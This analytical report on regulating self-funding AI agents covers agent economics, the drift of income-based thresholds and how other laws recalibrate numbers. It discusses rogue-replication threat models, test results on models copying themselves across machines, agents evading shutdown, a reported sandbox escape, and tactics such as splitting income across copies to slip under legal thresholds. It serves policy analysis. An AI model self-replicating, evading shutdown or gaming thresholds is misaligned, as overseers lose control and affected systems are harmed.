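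At $0.09 a job, an agent that completes 400 jobs a day exactly covers its costs. At any higher price it makes a surplus, which attracts more agents until the price falls to $0.09. An agent that can find only 100 jobs a day loses $4.50 daily at that price. One that can find 1,000 breaks even at $0.081, so it can undercut the others.

Agents with an owner can charge even less. If a firm already pays for the servers and accounts, its agent can accept any price above $0.075 and still add to the firm's profit. Some owners will also have flat subscriptions, so an extra job costs them nothing until they reach a usage limit. A self-funding agent has to recover all its costs from customers, so in a price war it is likely to fail before agents with owners do.

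Thin margins also leave little room for mistakes. At the original prices, an agent paid only for successful jobs covers its inference if 15% of its jobs succeed ($0.75 out of $5). At the new prices it needs 83% ($0.075 out of $0.09), and that leaves nothing for the other $6 of costs. If a tenth of its customers don't pay, the number of jobs it needs rises from 400 to 1,000. If they all pay but each job carries a one-cent payment fee, the number rises to 1,200.

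An agent can work on several jobs at once, so it probably has time to do 400 a day. Finding the customers is harder. The agent behind the 79-day log found one customer. A single customer might order all 400 jobs, but a customer with that much routine work has an obvious reason to buy the tokens directly instead of hiring the agent.

Some customers already appear to be using AI themselves instead of hiring someone. In a survey of 1,106 employed US adults listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, one in five said that AI now does work they used to give to a coworker or contractor. A freelance agent looking for contract work would therefore compete with the client's own chatbot, among others.

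### Where the price of work could hold up

The $0.09 price assumes that many agents can do the same job and that customers know it. The price could stay much higher in several situations.

The most important case is work whose price still follows human wages. Suppose that customers want 1,000 jobs done a day and that agents can do only 300 of them, because few agents are good enough or because clients don't trust them. People do the other 700, so the price has to be high enough for them to take the work. The agents can charge nearly the same price and keep the difference between it and their costs. If inference prices fall, the whole saving adds to their surplus, and the third step in the argument for drift holds.

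This lasts only while agents are in short supply. Once they can do all 1,000 jobs, human wages no longer keep the price up, and it can drop quickly towards the agents' own costs. An agent's coverage ratio could therefore rise for a year or two as inference gets cheaper, then collapse within months, with no change in what the agent can do. The Remote Labor Index suggests that much freelance work still needs humans, but that this is changing fast. The best agent's completion rate rose from one project in forty to two in five in about a year.

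Scarce skills can keep prices up as well. SemiAnalysis built its GDPx benchmark around fields where it expects the most capable models to matter most, including chip design, law, finance and quantitative trading. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that many tasks already can't justify the price of Fable 5.2, which suggests that an agent using the best model must look for valuable work.

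However, an agent's skill is scarce only if rivals can't buy it. Anyone can pay for Fable 5.2, and Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance falls by about two-thirds in its first quarter. To charge more for longer, an agent would need something that does not come with the model, such as private data or a good reputation. The newsletter that Fable 5.2 designed for Mollick used public records, so a competitor with the same model could copy it in an afternoon.

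Lower prices can also create new demand. Someone who would never pay $5 to have a document checked might pay $0.09 each to have a hundred checked. If 1,000 agents each do two jobs a day at $5 a job, customers buy 2,000 jobs a day and spend $10,000. For all 1,000 agents to break even after the price falls 98% to $0.09, customers would have to buy 400,000 jobs a day, more than tripling their spending to $36,000. If spending stayed at $10,000, the market would support about 280 agents.

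Growth on that scale is conceivable in AI. Emberson found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling about every month, and at that pace it would grow more than 200-fold in eight months. But those researchers use their employer's agents, so their demand raises the income of companies that sell inference and doesn't directly help an agent looking for clients.

Illicit income is a further exception, because competition between honest sellers does not limit what an agent could take by fraud or theft.

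### Is there enough work?

The number of agents competing in these markets depends partly on how many the world's chips can run. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimated this from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits production of AI chips. Li and Bye converted projected memory shipments for 2025 to 2027 into a number of chips, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once.

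With today's most capable models, the chips could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents. Running day and night, they would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion people. The estimate counts only hours, not the quality of the work, and delays in building data centres could postpone some of this capacity.

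If each of those 1.9 billion agents had to earn $30 a day, customers would have to pay them about $21 trillion a year. Almost none of the agents will need to earn that money, because firms and individuals will run them for their own purposes. But they will still do work that might otherwise have gone to an agent trying to support itself.

Li and Bye leave open whether demand will keep up with new computing capacity. If leading developers' revenues continue to grow fivefold a year, they will reach roughly $1 trillion annualized by the end of 2027. But if only a fifth of the new capacity served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion. With $1 trillion in revenue, between three-fifths and four-fifths of that fifth would have no buyers unless prices fell. Duane McMullen, a reader of their summary, called current prices a big assumption because, he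 said, API prices halve every quarter.

There was no sign of a glut in 2026. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply, and the rise in chip rents described earlier fits this.

Neither a shortage nor a glut of computing capacity is clearly good for a self-funding agent. A shortage limits the number of rivals and helps keep the price of work near human wages, but it also slows the fall in the agent's inference costs. A glut would make inference very cheap for the agent, but also for its competitors. Self-funding would be easiest with cheap tokens and few competitors, and that combination is most likely in work that agents have only just become able to do, or that clients have only just begun to trust them with.

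## How a self-funding threshold drifts under different wordings

A legislature that wanted stricter rules for self-funding agents could define such agents in at least three ways. It could name a fixed sum ("earns more than $900 a month"), compare income with expenses ("earns more than its running cost"), or rely on a test ("was shown able to sustain itself"). The fourth step in the argument for drift is that an economic threshold eventually covers different systems from the ones its drafters intended. Whether that happens, and in which direction, depends heavily on the wording.

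The $30-a-day agent described earlier costs $900 a month to run. If inference gets 13 times cheaper over a year and the agent's other costs don't change, it will then cost about $236 a month. The next table includes two agents with these costs, an agent that always uses the newest model and so saves nothing, and a trivial program. Each earns the same amount every month, and the test takes place only once, when the law takes effect.

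| System | Monthly income | Monthly running cost | Fixed sum of $900 | Ratio above 1 | One-off test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-paid agent | $1,000 | $900, then $236 | Catches it from the start | Catches it from the start | Pass |
| Routine agent | $300 | $900, then $236 | Never catches it | Catches it once it breaks even | Fail, though it might pass a year later |
| Agent on the newest model | $1,500 | $3,000 throughout | Catches it, although it loses money | Never catches it | Fail |
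| Trivial program | $3 | $2 throughout | Never catches it | Catches it from the start | Pass, if anybody tests it |

### A fixed sum

Drafters would choose $900 because a typical agent costs that much to run when they write the law, so such an agent breaks even at exactly that sum. The threshold is wrong for some other agents from the first day, since the agent on the newest model is still losing $1,500 a month when it crosses it.

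A year later, the law's $900 threshold is too high for the typical agent too. If inference gets 13 times cheaper each year, every agent with the same costs that earns between $236 and $900 a month now sustains itself, but the law doesn't cover it. The routine agent joins this group after about eight months at that rate, or after 14 months at the 4.7-fold rate for older abilities. Even at the slower rate, the typical agent costs only $333 a month after a year, little more than a third of the law's threshold.

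Lower costs also make a fixed threshold easier to avoid. Suppose an agent earns $1,000 a month and its owner divides its customers among four copies, so that each earns $250. At the original prices, the four copies would cost $3,600 a month to run, so the owner would lose money. A year later they would cost $944, so each copy would cover its own costs while earning far less than the $900 threshold. The law could count the income of related copies together, but a regulator would first have to discover that they are related.

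A fixed sum can also drift the other way. In the price war described earlier, an agent charges 9 cents a job, spends 7.5 cents of that on inference, and pays $6 a day for everything else. With 340 jobs a day, it would take in $918 a month and spend $945. The law would cover this agent even though it loses money. A fixed sum therefore misses self-funding agents if cheap inference lowers their costs, but it may cover agents that don't fund themselves if competition turns the saving into lower prices and more jobs.

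The main advantage of a fixed sum is that a regulator can enforce it using only income records. The other two wordings require much more information.

### A ratio of income to running cost

This wording closely follows Qu and colleagues' break-even condition. The routine agent's coverage ratio is 0.33 when the law takes effect and 1.27 a year later. The law begins to apply to the agent in the month it breaks even, without anyone having to update a number.

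However, the number of agents above the line grows quickly. If costs fall from $900 to $236, any agent with those costs that starts with a ratio above 0.26 will cross the line within the year, provided its income holds up. Qu and colleagues expect this growth. They argue that an agent need not be profitable at everything or all the time, and that more activities can pay for an agent as models and infrastructure get cheaper.

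Some programs that meet a ratio threshold are trivial. A program that earns $3 a month from a web page and costs $2 to host has a ratio of 1.5, higher than the routine agent's. Such a program could also copy itself. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes EternalSeedBox, a program that rents a server with Bitcoin and shares freely licensed videos. Every twelve hours it checks its balance and follows fixed rules. It can extend its lease, pay for a copy on another server or, when its money has nearly run out, send the remainder to the richest copy it can find.

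Each copy costs €98 for 30 days, or €3.27 a day, and becomes self-funding if it earns more than that. Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the program only in simulation and left open who would pay it. If people did pay, a ratio threshold would treat a fleet of video servers the same as a fleet of capable AI agents. A definition of "AI system" might exclude the servers, but then the definition, rather than the ratio, would be separating dangerous programs from harmless ones.

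The servers are also easier to control than you might expect from their finances. Each copy checks a public code repository every minute and installs any new version it finds, so whoever controls the repository can change or stop all of them.

A ratio also depends on what counts as a cost. The owner of the routine agent could charge it a "licence fee" of $65 a month, which would raise its costs to $301 and lower its ratio to just below 1. The agent would be as hard to shut down as before. The same question arises under the dual-wallet arrangement, in which each copy passes part of its surplus to the developer. If the law treats that payment as a running cost, the developer can keep every copy below the threshold by taking the whole surplus. A law that ignores payments to owners has to distinguish them from real bills, such as rent for a server the owner provides.

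### A capability test

Unlike either of the income measures, a test can flag a system before it has earned anything. But somebody has to design the test, and Qu and colleagues point out that no comprehensive benchmarks measure an agent's income and costs together.

The nearest precedent is RepliBench (2025), a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It measures skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines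 and stay there.

More recent models have also completed the later steps. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests at Anthropic. According to a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), GLM-5.2 had to spread an 8-billion-parameter model to eight machines on an isolated network. It reached all eight in four of five runs and seven in the other. Because the model it spread was far smaller than GLM-5.2, the result is weaker evidence that GLM-5.2 could spread its own weights.

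In October, models with up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman estimated that models of this size would match GLM-5.2's result by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

A list of dangerous models based on tests from 2023 or 2025 would therefore have missed most of the models that matter in late 2026, because those models didn't exist yet. Regular testing of new models can fix this. It is harder to deal with a model that fails a test but would later pass it without having changed.

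Suppose the routine agent fails because it spends $900 a month and earns $300. If it stayed on the same model and that model's list price fell by the 7% a year that Zhu measured, it would still spend $850 a month after a year and fail again. It could pass by switching to a cheaper model, but the law would probably treat that as a new system.

Better scaffolding could make much more difference. AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffolding around one leading model for a set of hacking tasks. The improved version reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens the ordinary one needed. With the same saving, and no change in the model or the price of a token, the routine agent's inference cost would fall from $24 to $3.12 a day and its total cost to $274 a month, which its income covers. An agent that was already carefully tuned would save less, and a result from hacking tasks may not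 carry over to paid work. Still, the example suggests that a failed test can go out of date in weeks.

Agents can also improve by using one another's experience. 华尔街见闻 reports that in the Anthropic tests, passing debugging notes from one generation of copies to the next raised the success rate of installing a model from 45% to as much as 84%.

A passing result can also become outdated. A model that could earn $1,000 a month when tested may earn $200 once competitors offer the same work, but strict rules would still apply to it.

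Even a current result measures only ability. AISI cautions that a perfect RepliBench score would not mean that a model could copy itself in the real world, or that it would try without instructions. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) also separates success at replication from the risk of it. Its tests measured how often and how severely more than 20 agents replicated beyond control during realistic tasks. The results suggest that this risk is widespread when agents work under operational pressure. A law based only on the success rate would not distinguish an agent that copies itself when told to from one that does so unprompted.

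### When self-funding no longer marks danger

These thresholds can fail in two ways. A fixed sum in the law may no longer match the point at which an agent funds itself, as happens when the sum stays at $900 while the cost of running the agent falls to $236. Or the law may identify self-funding agents correctly, but self-funding may no longer be a sign of danger, as with the program that earns $3.

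A regulator can detect an outdated number by comparing it with agents' bills. To judge whether self-funding still indicates danger, the regulator needs to know how a self-funding agent would cause harm. One common worry is that it would copy itself. An agent with a surplus can pay for a copy, the copy can earn a surplus too, and the population might grow until nobody can shut down every copy.

A simple model gives the speed of this process. If an agent has a monthly surplus of s and a new copy costs K to start, then

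months needed to fund one copy = K / s

A year after the law takes effect, the routine agent earns $300 a month and costs $236 a month to run, so s is $64. Suppose starting a copy costs as much as running it for a month, which makes K $236. The agent can then pay for a new copy about every 3.7 months (236/64).

When K equals one month's running cost, s/K is the coverage ratio minus 1. The routine agent has a ratio of 1.27, so it can fund 0.27 copies a month. The next table gives s/K for the other systems that can fund themselves.

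| System | Monthly surplus (s) | Cost of a copy (K) | Months per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-paid agent, at the start | $100 | $900 | 9 |
| Well-paid agent, a year later | $764 | $236 | 0.3 |
| Routine agent, a year later | $64 | $236 | 3.7 |
| Trivial program | $1 | $2 | 2 |

Cheaper inference speeds up growth by raising the surplus and lowering the cost of a copy. The well-paid agent goes from one copy every nine months to one every nine days on the same income. The trivial program multiplies faster than the routine agent. A high ratio can indicate rapid growth, but not what the copies could do.

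The size of the population also depends on whether the agents pool their earnings. If each copy of the routine agent keeps its own earnings, the population doubles every 3.7 months and reaches eight after 11 months. With a shared wallet, the second agent's income helps pay for the third, and there are 15 agents after 12 months. However, the developer can empty a shared wallet, which makes this faster growth easier to stop.

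### What stops the growth

The model assumes that every new copy earns as much as the first. That is plausible for two or three copies, but eventually they compete for the same customers. Suppose customers spend $3,000 a month on the kind of work the routine agent does. Ten agents can earn $300 each. Twelve earn $250 each and have almost nothing left after costs, and thirteen earn $231 each and lose money. The largest population that can sustain itself is

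N = D / C

where D is what customers spend in a month and C is the monthly running cost of one agent. When an agent cost $900 a month, this market could support only three. The fall in cost therefore quadruples the possible population, but it doesn't produce unlimited growth. If competition also reduces what customers spend, the limit is lower.

Dogariu and Pouwelse's simulations show how much the result depends on the source of income. With €10,000 at the start and no income, the video servers multiplied to 33, and every copy started within the first 25 days. The last one expired on day 153. A regulator who counted copies in the first month would have seen rapid growth, even though the starting money was paying for all of it.

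In a second simulation, which included income, the fleet mostly held between 40 and 80 live copies over 510 days. But the simulated customers paid ten times the rent, partly because the test network lost about half of all payments. Total payments also rose with the number of copies, so each new copy brought its own customers. Payments stopped when the fleet reached 60 copies and resumed when it fell to 40, because the computer running the simulation required a limit. The experiment is good evidence that the copying software works, but it can't show whether a real market would support such a fleet.

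Reserves slow growth as well. With default settings, an EternalSeedBox server must have enough money left to run for 90 days after it pays for a copy. If the routine agent followed the same rule, it would need $944 before its first copy, $236 for the copy and $708 in reserve, and would take almost 15 months to save it. In the simulation with income, copies that kept small reserves reproduced about 50% faster than cautious ones and did not die more often when income stopped. The pauses were short, though, and longer ones might have favoured the cautious copies.

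Shutdowns can turn this growth into decline. If each copy of the routine agent keeps its own money and loses it when shut down, half of the copies must survive for 3.7 months to keep the population level. The population therefore shrinks if more than about 17% of copies disappear each month. If the copies share a wallet that survives shutdowns, the limit is about 27%. These limits quantify Qu and colleagues' condition for a line of copies to persist. A law that applies to agents as soon as they break even treats them the same whether their hosts shut down 1% or a third of them each month.

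Larger populations could also have advantages that the simple model leaves out. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) adapts a model from ecology in which a population changes by additions minus losses, and the agents' collective ability depends on how many there are. If they collaborate strongly enough, a large population can grow where a small one would decline, even if no individual agent improves. New members could be recruited from existing agents rather than copied. The result is theoretical, and nobody has established how much real agents gain from collaborating. If the gain is large, one agent's finances are a poor guide to what a thousand agents could do.

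Some replicators would need no income. Zhou and Freeman consider a model that spreads across hijacked household devices, such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes. The devices' owners would pay for the electricity, so running and copying the model would cost almost nothing. The population might double within days, and no one could shut it off from a central point. If this system earned nothing, it would not meet a threshold defined as a fixed sum or a ratio, although it would be much harder to stop than the routine agent.

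### METR's analysis of rogue replication

In November 2024, METR published an analysis of rogue replication, in which agents outside human control obtain resources, make copies of themselves and avoid shutdown. METR examined whether income or computing power might limit the number of such agents and found no decisive barrier. It estimated that agents with 5% of the market for business email fraud, in which criminals trick firms into sending them payments, would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The agents might get computing power by buying gaming graphics cards or hiding behind shell companies.

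If agents committed fraud on that scale, running costs would limit them much less than they limit a freelance agent. An income of $200 million a year would support about 18,500 agents at $900 a month each, or about 70,000 at $236. But agents may not be able to take 5% of that market, and banks and police would presumably respond long before they did.

METR nevertheless gave this threshold lower priority than the ability to speed up AI research, and there is a good case for that order. Renting servers, receiving payments and installing software take roughly the skills of a competent software engineer, while the worst outcomes that researchers fear require expert hacking or the ability to build more powerful AI. An agent could meet the self-funding threshold long before it could do either. A model that can speed up research is also a concern while it still runs on its developer's own servers,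 where it doesn't need to earn money.

Self-funding may still be useful as a lower limit. A model that can't obtain money and computing power by itself is unlikely to do great damage after escaping, so a failed test gives some reassurance, though a pass is much less informative. The reassurance covers only what a model could do alone, since a developer might give it access to systems it could never have reached by itself.

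*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also defines rogue replication without mentioning earnings. Under its definition, agents copy themselves, secure computing power and evade shutdown, and the population outlives the task people deployed it for. The definition covers an agent that steals computing power but not a solvent agent that stays on one server.

### Cheap agents and the frontier

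The most important objection to treating cheaper self-funding as more dangerous is that a cheap agent is weak compared with the best systems of its day. An agent that can run on $236 a month instead of $900 does so by using a model that others have already surpassed. An agent as capable as the best one of October 2025 would be much cheaper to run a year later, but the banks, hosts and security teams it faced would have access to far better models.

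Even a very large population of weak agents may not have much computing power. For the Anthropic study, researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 TV boxes that cost $55 each. The model produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day. They then considered a network of two million hijacked devices, about as many as one real criminal network had infected at its peak. 华尔街见闻 reports that such a network could run 133,000 copies of the model, with a combined output equal to that of about 40 H100 chips.

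That comparison is accurate only to an order of magnitude, but it indicates the scale of the threat. At October's price of $2.74 an hour per chip, anyone could rent 40 H100s for about $2,600 a day. A rogue population of agents would have to match leading laboratories' progress with a tiny fraction of their computing power, and running more agents would make it easier to detect. If it fell behind, it could also lose income, because customers could buy better work from newer agents.

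This argument is convincing for harms that depend on beating a well-equipped defender, but much less so where the defence doesn't improve. Makers of cheap TV boxes may never fix their security flaws, and people don't become harder to deceive each time a laboratory releases a new model. A level of skill that is enough to take over an unprotected device or run a convincing fraud is still enough when better models exist, and a lower price lets more agents use it.

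AISI describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between defenders learning of a dangerous ability and malicious users gaining practical access to it. Governments and companies can use it to strengthen their defences. When an agent with the ability becomes cheap enough to fund itself, the buffer has probably ended or is about to. The agent may be little more than a nuisance if defenders have used the time well. Otherwise, it could do as much harm as an expensive one would have done a year earlier, and its owner could no longer stop it by refusing to pay.

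The weakness of cheap agents relative to the best systems also depends on the frontier continuing to advance. If governments or laboratories halted development of stronger models because of a serious danger, agents already outside human control would have no reason to comply, and the gap could narrow. The agents would still have far less computing power than a laboratory, and a government able to enforce a halt could probably restrict their access to chips too. But the government would have to find the agents first, whereas it would already know where the laboratories were.

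## Ways to recalibrate a threshold, and how they have worked in other laws

The argument for drift ends with the claim that a self-funding threshold needs periodic recalibration. Legislators face the same problem when conditions change after they write a number into a law. They have left the number alone, indexed it, revised it repeatedly, given an agency power to amend it, or ordered regular reviews.

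### No revision: the $10,000 cash report

Banks in the United States must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. The Treasury set that figure in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. The Government Accountability Office's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) puts the 2023 equivalent at about $72,880. By 2023, the limit had lost six-sevenths of its value, at a rate of about 4% a year.

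Banks and other firms filed about 167 million of these reports in the fiscal years 2014 to 2023. If the limit had been adjusted for inflation, they would have filed at least 90% fewer each year. Law enforcement agencies used the government's main search portal to look at only about 5.4% of the reports filed in that decade.

Congress ordered the Treasury to review the $10,000 limit and report by January 2022. The limit was unchanged in April 2026, when America's Credit Unions, a trade group, was asking regulators to raise it, according to CU Times' *Credit unions encourage FinCEN to raise reporting thresholds* (2026).

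A self-funding threshold that isn't updated would probably err in the opposite direction from the $10,000 bank reporting threshold. Inflation makes $10,000 easier to reach, so the reporting law covers too many ordinary transactions. Falling inference costs would leave a $900 threshold too high, so the law would miss agents that fund themselves. Banks have a reason to complain because they pay for needless reports, but no one is charged when the law misses an agent, and the agent's owner has a reason to keep quiet.

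### Automatic indexing: merger notification

Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the government first. In 2000, Congress raised the main threshold from $15 million to $50 million and required annual adjustments from 2005 onward for changes in gross national product. By 2025, it had risen to $126.4 million.

The Federal Trade Commission applies the formula without a new law and publishes each figure about a month before it takes effect. The formula can also lower the threshold, as it did in 2010 and 2021 after the economy shrank. An index for self-funding would mostly have to move down.

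Indexing keeps the threshold at roughly the same size relative to the economy, but size may be the wrong thing to measure. A large firm can still remove a promising rival by buying it for less than the threshold.

### Repeated revision: exports of fast computers

In the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of fast computers, measuring their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second. From 1996, sellers needed a licence to export a machine rated above 7,000 to a civilian buyer in a group of countries that included China and Russia. Ordinary business computers kept getting faster, so the government raised the limit several times. By 2002 it was 190,000, about 27 times the 1996 level, having grown by an average factor of 1.7 a year.

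Each increase required officials to decide again which machines mattered for security. Congress also slowed the process with a 1997 law that made the president wait 180 days before raising a related threshold, above which exporters had to notify the government in advance. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days.

The measure itself also became outdated. Buyers could link many unrestricted computers into a cluster more powerful than a restricted one, and the formula no longer compared new processors well. In 2006, after officials had kept changing the threshold for a decade, the Commerce Department replaced the measure with a different one.

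### Delegated power: the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds 10^25. The European Commission can change this threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either body can extend that period by another three months.

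The Act also allows for individual exceptions. A developer can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it. A law on self-funding agents could copy this, letting a regulator act against a dangerous agent without waiting for the threshold to change.

Changing a threshold through delegated powers is faster than passing a new law, but someone still has to decide to use those powers. The EU AI Act's threshold was still 10^25 floating-point operations when the duties for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, a year after the Act entered into force. The objection period would also make a self-funding threshold less accurate. If inference prices fell 13-fold a year, a threshold based on them would be 3.6 times too high after a six-month wait.

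### Scheduled review: California's SB 53

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the European number. It applies its strictest duties to developers of such models that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each year, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions, starting with a report due by January 1, 2027. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what it must consider, including three practical questions:

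- Can developers tell before they train or release a model whether the law will cover them?
- Is it simple to determine who is covered?
- Can outsiders verify the answer?

The department can only recommend changes. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators replaced that power with the annual report, according to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. An earlier draft also set the revenue threshold at $100 million.

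In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. OpenAI did not have to report this under SB 53, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, because the reporting duty covers incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. A different compute threshold would not have changed either of these limits.

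In September, the governor ordered a separate review. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts to build bioweapons with AI, as well as agents that worked, sometimes together, to defeat security measures. The resulting recommendations appeared on November 18, more than six weeks before the scheduled report's due date. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes proposals for mandatory standards, independent testing and an emergency power to order a shutdown. These proposals would change what the law requires, a bigger step than updating its definitions.

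### Training compute as a parallel

Training compute is the closest parallel to self-funding. Regulators can use either as a numerical proxy for danger, but technical progress changes how much danger a given number indicates.

In 2025, the main concern was that a compute threshold would cover too many models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified xAI's Grok-3, released that February, as the first model in its data above 10^26 operations. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, based on trends in investment, hardware and the number of models. The 2030 projection was 61 if investment levelled off and 528 if it boomed.

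Those projections cover only notable models and count a base model and its later variants as one, so a regulator could face a longer list. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to raise the threshold over time or cope with many models. In *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law firm Orrick gives the same concern as the reason for California's annual review.

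More recent evidence suggests that the threshold can also cover too few models. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. These included models that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms, which lets developers train more capable models with the same compute.

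*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the figure includes the later stages of training. California's definition also counts those stages, so the two numbers are comparable. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models, so the largest, such as Mythos and Fable, could still have exceeded 10^26. If one did, Anthropic would count as a frontier developer under SB 53, but its smaller models would not count as frontier models, however capable they were.

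A compute threshold can therefore cover more models each year and still miss some of the most capable. Raising it would cover fewer models but miss more of the capable ones trained with less compute, while lowering it would include those along with many ordinary models. Recalibration cannot fix both problems because models trained with the same compute now differ too much in ability.

Replacing the measure may not help either. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories set limits partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

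One problem is that later training can make a model more capable without changing its loss. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index. Kaplan also warns that limiting only pretraining could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might create its own safety risks. Anthropic instead proposes combining several measures, including a model's final capabilities and its ability to evade monitoring.

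A self-funding threshold has a similar weakness. Even with an index that tracked break-even perfectly, it would still cover solvent agents if most of them became harmless.

### How quickly a self-funding figure goes out of date

None of these laws had to keep up with a change as fast as the fall in inference prices. The next table shows how long inference prices would take to fall by as much as each economic or technical threshold changed or needed to change.

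| Threshold | Size of change | Time it took | Time at 13-fold a year | Time at 4.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash reports (the increase inflation would have required) | 7.3-fold | 51 years | 9 months | 15 months |
| Merger notification | 2.5-fold | 21 years | 4 months | 7 months |
| Computer exports | 27-fold | 6 years | 15 months | 26 months |

Half a century without an update therefore put the cash-reporting threshold as far out of date as nine months would put a threshold based on inference prices. Even the export limit, which officials revised repeatedly, changed at a small fraction of the speed at which inference prices fall.

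If inference prices fall at the average rate of 47% a quarter, a price written into law would be 1.9 times the actual price after one quarter and 13 times after a year. At 32% a quarter, the rate for older abilities, it would be 1.5 times the actual price after one quarter and 4.7 times after a year.

The error in an agent's total running cost is smaller, because the costs of servers, tools and fees don't change with inference prices. The next table compares the two errors for the agent from earlier sections, which costs $900 a month, with $720 for inference and $180 for everything else. It assumes the $180 stays the same.

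| Time since the last revision | Inference price, falling 47% a quarter | Running cost | Inference price, falling 32% a quarter | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.2 times too high | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| One quarter | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Two quarters | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| One year | 13 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 2.7 |

Revising the threshold annually, as the United States does for mergers, would leave it almost four times too high by the end of the first year if inference costs fell at the faster rate, and nearly three times too high at the slower rate. With quarterly revision, it would be at most 1.6 times too high.

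Indexing the threshold directly to inference prices would create the opposite problem. After a year in which prices fell 13-fold, the threshold would drop from $900 to $69, but the agent would still cost $236 a month to run. The law would then cover an agent that earned $100 a month and lost $136. After a second year at that rate, the threshold would be about $5 and the running cost $184, so almost any program with a paying customer would exceed the threshold.

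### What an index would need

A better index would track the total cost of keeping an agent running. It would need a reference agent, a basket of costs, a publisher and a rule for replacing old benchmarks.

The reference agent is a specified program doing a specified amount of work each month, for example processing 1,000 forms to a fixed standard of accuracy. The publisher would calculate the lowest cost of doing that work at current prices. The hacking tests described earlier suggest that better scaffolding could cut the $900 agent's cost to $274 without any change in prices, so a poorly designed reference agent would set the threshold far above the cost of running a well-designed one.

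The threshold in any month would then be

T = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + ... + qₙpₙ

- T is the income above which the law applies.
- q₁ to qₙ are the quantities of each item that the reference agent uses in a month, such as tokens or hours of server time.
- p₁ to pₙ are the current prices of those items.

Suppose the $180 of other costs consists of $60 for servers, $60 for tools, and $60 for payments and accounts. If inference gets 13 times cheaper in a year and nothing else changes, T falls from $900 to $236. If server rents also rise 40%, as the price of one-year H100 contracts did in 2026, T falls only to $260. An index based only on token prices would miss the rise in server rents.

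The publisher would also have to update the quantities in the index. An agent that used three times as many tokens after a year would cost $346 a month, and an index still based on the old usage would put the threshold a third too low. But the publisher would have to leave out any extra tokens that agents use for harder work.

The choice of price data could matter even more. If the index used the 40% annual fall in Zhu's quality-adjusted list prices, inference for the reference agent would still cost $432 after a year and the threshold would be $612. With Epoch's 13-fold fall, the threshold would be $236. An agent earning $400 would fund itself under Epoch's data but not under Zhu's, so a legislature could not leave this choice to the publisher as a technical detail.

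The publisher should have no financial interest in the result, which rules out companies that sell models. Those companies would still influence the figure through their prices. If the reference agent used GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's 80% price cut would have lowered its monthly cost from $900 to $324 in a day. Averaging the last three months' costs would bring the threshold down in steps, to $708, $516 and then $324, but it would be too high until the last step.

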